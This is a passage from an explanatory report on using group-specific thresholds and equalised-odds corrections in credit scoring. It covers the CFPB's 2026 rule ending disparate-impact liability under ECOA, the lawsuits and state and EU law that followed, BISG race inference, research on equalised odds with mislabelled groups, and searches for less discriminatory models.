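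A better argument for allowing group thresholds is that they can give people who would repay the same chance of a loan whatever their race, which is arguably the purpose of a ban on discrimination. But a law that allowed racial thresholds whenever statistics supported them would also let lenders require higher scores from black applicants, as the profit-maximising lender in the 2016 study of credit scores generally would have done. Allowing only thresholds that help a disadvantaged group would solve this problem, but that rule would not permit equalised odds in the portfolio, which takes loans away from 120 people in group A.

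Lenders might also argue that they need group thresholds to avoid liability for disparate impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that an employer may take a race-conscious step for this reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable. A lender relying on this reasoning would have to show that it faced such liability and that no neutral change would remove it. The government now denies that ECOA creates this liability.

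Until 2026 the most promising route was the special purpose credit programme, which ECOA exempts from its ban on discrimination. A for-profit lender could write a plan to serve a class of people who, by its customary standards, probably would not get credit or would get it on worse terms, and could require members of that class to share a race or sex. A lower threshold for group B fits this description fairly well, but the exemption does not cover refusing people in group A whom the model approves, because it applies only to credit offered under the programme and not to the lender's ordinary loans.

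Age is a partial exception. Federal rules let a statistically sound scoring system use age to predict repayment, provided age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. Most of the credit experiments compared people under 25 with everyone else. The exception does not clearly cover a lower threshold for the younger group if the threshold is meant to equalise error rates rather than improve prediction.

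### The federal rule of April 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the rules that implement ECOA. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, removes the test and adds a statement that ECOA does not provide for it. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

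The CFPB's legal argument is based on the wording of the statutes. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. It said that a discrimination law does so when its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act refers to consequences when it forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. The CFPB finds no comparable wording in ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, and considers the earlier regulation mistaken because that regulation relied only on legislative history.

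Opponents have several replies:

- A Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs*, the leading employment case on disparate impact, as a guide.
- ECOA tells courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are not. This is suggestive at best, since a lender can also break ECOA's rules on notices by accident.
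- *Inclusive Communities* also applied disparate impact to the section of the Fair Housing Act on mortgage lending, which contains no language about effects and is worded much like ECOA.

The mortgage section is the hardest point for the bureau. The bureau replies that the Supreme Court gave almost no reasoning about that section and relied on an older case in which neighbouring words did refer to effects. ECOA has no such words anywhere. That difference is real, but accepting the bureau's argument would require a court to read two similar bans on lending discrimination in opposite ways. Among the federal appeals courts, the Ninth Circuit has held that ECOA covers disparate impact, while the Sixth and D.C. Circuits have assumed that it does without deciding.

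The bureau also worried that fear of disparate-impact claims leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies. Opponents answered that the bureau had given no example of this. A lender that adopted group thresholds would be an example. Some opponents added that applicants do not compete for credit as they do for college places, so disparate-impact liability need not disadvantage anyone. This is true of a lender that finds a better score, but a lender that equalises error rates by refusing people in the better-off group does disadvantage them.

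A new official comment further weakens the argument from purpose. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), neutral criteria are still unlawful if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. The comment therefore covers helping a group as well as harming it. If a lender may not favour a group through a proxy, it presumably may not do so by using the protected characteristic itself.

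The rule also prevents most uses of special purpose credit programmes to set thresholds by group. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. For other protected characteristics, such as age or religion, the lender must have evidence that each borrower would have been refused credit because of that characteristic without the programme. A lender whose score ignores religion could hardly produce such evidence, because it refuses people for their credit records. The bureau had already withdrawn its earlier guidance on these programmes in June (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*). The new limits do not apply to non-profit organisations, and Greenberg Traurig note that ECOA has a separate exemption for programmes that other laws expressly authorise.

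### The lawsuits

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. BLDS supplies statistical analysis to financial institutions and others, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the rule is arbitrary, violates ECOA and exceeds the bureau's powers. They also challenge the appointment of the bureau's acting director, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

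They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that both sides agreed to seek judgment without a trial, mainly on the rulemaking record, and that Judge Beryl Howell set deadlines for written arguments that run to 12 January 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal, that the case will reach the Supreme Court, and that the conservative majority there may well side with the bureau.

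The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development organisations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, says the suit challenges the end of disparate-impact liability, the limits on special purpose programmes, and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying.

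If the plaintiffs' challenge to the rule restored disparate-impact liability, lenders would again have a reason to narrow their approval gaps, but setting thresholds by race would still be disparate treatment. Restoring the old terms for special purpose programmes would affect group thresholds more, because a for-profit lender could again use a written plan to lower its threshold for a group.

### Mortgages and state law

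Lenders in the United States can still face disparate-impact claims. *Inclusive Communities* still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and borrowers can bring their own claims under ECOA. Greenberg Traurig point out that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. However, Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, like the CFPB, has stopped bringing disparate-impact claims.

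Some states are moving the other way. On the day the federal rule appeared, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

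New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026) sets out the association's case in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says the rule lets a challenger rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without having to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. In home lending, the business must then prove that it had no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. The association argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices, which ECOA and the Fair Housing Act forbid.

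This is where disparate treatment and disparate impact conflict most directly, although no court has yet tested the association's account of the rule. The argument is convincing if a lender can narrow its gaps only by setting thresholds by race, but much weaker if the lender can choose a different model that does not use race.

### The European Union

EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Its directives ban both kinds of discrimination based on race, ethnic origin or sex in access to goods and services, including credit. Separate thresholds for men and women would normally be direct discrimination. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics justified it. Member states may adopt positive action measures to make up for disadvantages linked to race or sex, but this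 does not give lenders a general right to design their own measures.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of these systems must examine their data for bias, manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. The Act does not require demographic parity, equalised odds or any other statistical criterion. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

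Article 10(5) of the Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends.

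These conditions suit a developer that needs ethnic data to test or retrain a model, but they are a poor fit for group thresholds, because a lender would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used them. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, also excludes sensitive data such as ethnicity from assessments of creditworthiness. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so a lender can hold them more easily, but the ban on sex discrimination still applies.

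### Inferring race from name and address

Even a lender that only wants to measure its error rates by race often lacks the data. Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking applicants for their race, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because federal rules require mortgage lenders to ask so that regulators can monitor them. Lenders that offer car loans, personal loans or credit cards usually have to infer race.

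The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. For each race,

Pr(race | surname, area) is proportional to Pr(race | surname) × Pr(area | race).

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are black and 40% are white. The applicant lives in an area that is home to one in 10,000 of the country's black people and four in 10,000 of its white people. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white, so the applicant has a 0.6/2.2, or 27%, chance of being black. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname has no bearing on where they live.

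An analyst can use the 27% as a weight, or label the applicant white because that is more likely. Labelling makes the records more definite but misclassifies many people. The CFPB used BISG in its cases against car lenders in the 2010s. One industry commenter on the 2026 rule cited those cases as an abuse of disparate impact, while others asked the bureau to confirm that lenders may still use such estimates to check their own compliance.

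### Equalised odds with wrong group labels

Post-processing might widen the gaps it is supposed to close if some group labels are wrong. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, worked out when this cannot happen. They studied the 2016 procedure for a yes/no model and two groups. In their setting, a lender fits the rule on records with some wrong labels but knows each new applicant's true group when applying it.

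They prove that neither the gap in true positive rates nor the gap in false positive rates can grow if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same outcome and the same true group, the model's decision is statistically independent of the recorded label.
- For repayers, the share of wrong labels in one group plus the share in the other is at most 100%, and neither share is itself 100%. The same holds for defaulters.

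If the shares of each group that are wrongly labelled add up to less than 100%, any existing gap narrows, and the remaining gap shrinks towards zero as the labels become more accurate. Even labels that were wrong for 40% of each group would meet this limit. But narrowing is guaranteed only if the independence condition also holds. Awasthi and colleagues found cases where a moderate breach of independence, or a tiny breach of the limit, made a gap wider.

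In the two-group portfolio, the correction weakens if a random fifth of the applicants in each group are recorded in the other. The recorded groups are then mixtures of the real ones, so their error rates look more alike and the procedure changes fewer decisions. It keeps 89% of the model's approvals in group A instead of 83%, and approves 9% of the applicants the model refused in group B instead of 17%.

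| | Original model | Equalised odds, correct labels | Wrong labels in fitting only | Wrong labels in fitting and decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, group A | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| TPR, group B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| FPR, group A | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| FPR, group B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Profit | 720 | 350 | 507 | 535 |

When only the labels used for fitting are wrong, the correction removes somewhat more than half of each gap. It also costs the lender less and makes fewer errors than the exact correction. Awasthi and colleagues usually saw the same pattern in simulations, where noisy labels seldom raised the overall error rate noticeably. They could prove it only when the model is informative, the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common, and labels are wrong at the same rate, at most one half, in all four.

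The last column of the table is closer to what a lender using BISG would face. A lender barred from asking for race when it fits the rule is also barred from asking when it decides on applications, so it would have to apply the thresholds to inferred groups. Awasthi and colleagues left this case to future work. In the portfolio, each gap then falls only from 20 points to about 12, and the lender assigns a fifth of applicants to the wrong group.

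Independence is also doubtful in lending. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that it is plausible when a lender infers race from surname and predicts repayment from income, but BISG also uses addresses. A black applicant who lives in a mostly white area is more likely to be labelled white, and may have a higher income and a better credit score than other black applicants. Errors in the race labels would then be correlated with the model's decisions even among people with the same outcome, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

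Their tests on real data had mixed results. Using a survey of 1,885 people, they predicted drug use and inferred each person's gender from two personality traits, getting the gender wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, the correction narrowed one gap from 0.085 to 0.076 and the other from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, one gap hardly changed and the other grew from 0.052 to 0.073, which they attribute to the small sample. In another test, they corrupted the labels only of people whom the model had misjudged, so the label errors were not independent of the model's errors. On census income data, even moderate corruption of this kind made the gaps far wider than before.

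The proofs also cover only two groups and full equalised odds. Awasthi and colleagues expect that the proofs can be extended to several racial groups at once and to equal opportunity.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In practice, American lenders that want to narrow their gaps mostly look for a different model and leave the threshold the same for everyone. Lawyers call a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well but has a smaller effect on a protected group a less discriminatory alternative. A typical search works as follows:

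- The lender trains many versions of its model, with different inputs and settings.
- It measures how well each version predicts repayment and how far approval rates differ between groups, often using BISG to estimate race.
- It discards versions that predict noticeably worse than the current model.
- From those that remain, it picks one with a smaller gap and checks it on new data.

The lender uses group labels only for testing. The finished model gives the same result for two applicants with the same features, whatever their race.

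In Woodworth and colleagues' example, a model based on payment records had identical error rates in both groups but was five points less accurate than one based on group membership. If the more accurate model had instead used a neutral feature that closely tracked group membership, the payment-records model would have been a candidate alternative. The lender and its critics would then have to argue whether five points of accuracy are too much to give up, which cannot be settled statistically.

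The final check on new data matters because a large search will turn up some models that look fair by luck. Suppose 500 models each have a true approval ratio of 0.80, and the test measures it with a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best of the 500 would appear to have a ratio of about 0.89. In practice, models tested on the same people have related errors, so the overestimate would be smaller, though not zero.

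The data also limit what a search for an alternative model can find, and retraining did little to close the accuracy gap that Blattner and Nelson studied. Searching is therefore less powerful than setting thresholds by group, which can reach exact parity with almost any score.

Searching for a less discriminatory model is legally safer than setting thresholds by group, though the 2026 rule has made this less certain. The official comment on proxies does not ban testing, and choosing between two models that both predict repayment is not the same as building a proxy for race. Yet a lender that picks a model because it approves more black applicants has considered race in designing its policy, which the CFPB said it wanted to discourage. Constrained training is more exposed to this objection than a search because its training objective refers to group membership. Mortgage lenders and lenders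 in states such as New Jersey and New York still have reason to search for less discriminatory models, since they can face disparate-impact claims.

### Trials by banks and regulators

Few published trials have tested these criteria inside the financial industry, and they concern measurement more than enforcement. In Singapore, the central bank's Veritas project brought banks and technology firms together to develop ways of checking AI systems for fairness. Its first method, published in January 2021, covered credit scoring and marketing. A firm using it states what it wants the system to achieve, identifies who could be disadvantaged, chooses a fairness measure that suits the case, and justifies any use of personal attributes. The project's software can calculate gaps in approval rates and error rates. Because the firm chooses the criterion, the method does not test whether equalised odds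 is the right one for lending.

Microsoft and the accounting firm EY tried Fairlearn on past loan decisions in 2020. EY reported that its original model had a gap of 15.3 percentage points between men and women in favourable decisions, and that its final model cut this to 0.43 points while preserving overall accuracy. The result is technically encouraging, but it doesn't include a figure for profit, and overall accuracy can hide a costly change in the mix of errors, as it does in the two-group portfolio.

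A public notebook recreates the problem with Taiwanese credit card data and an invented feature. It compares ThresholdOptimizer, which needs each applicant's sex when deciding, with retraining, which does not. An American lender could not safely use ThresholdOptimizer to set thresholds by sex, however well it performed.
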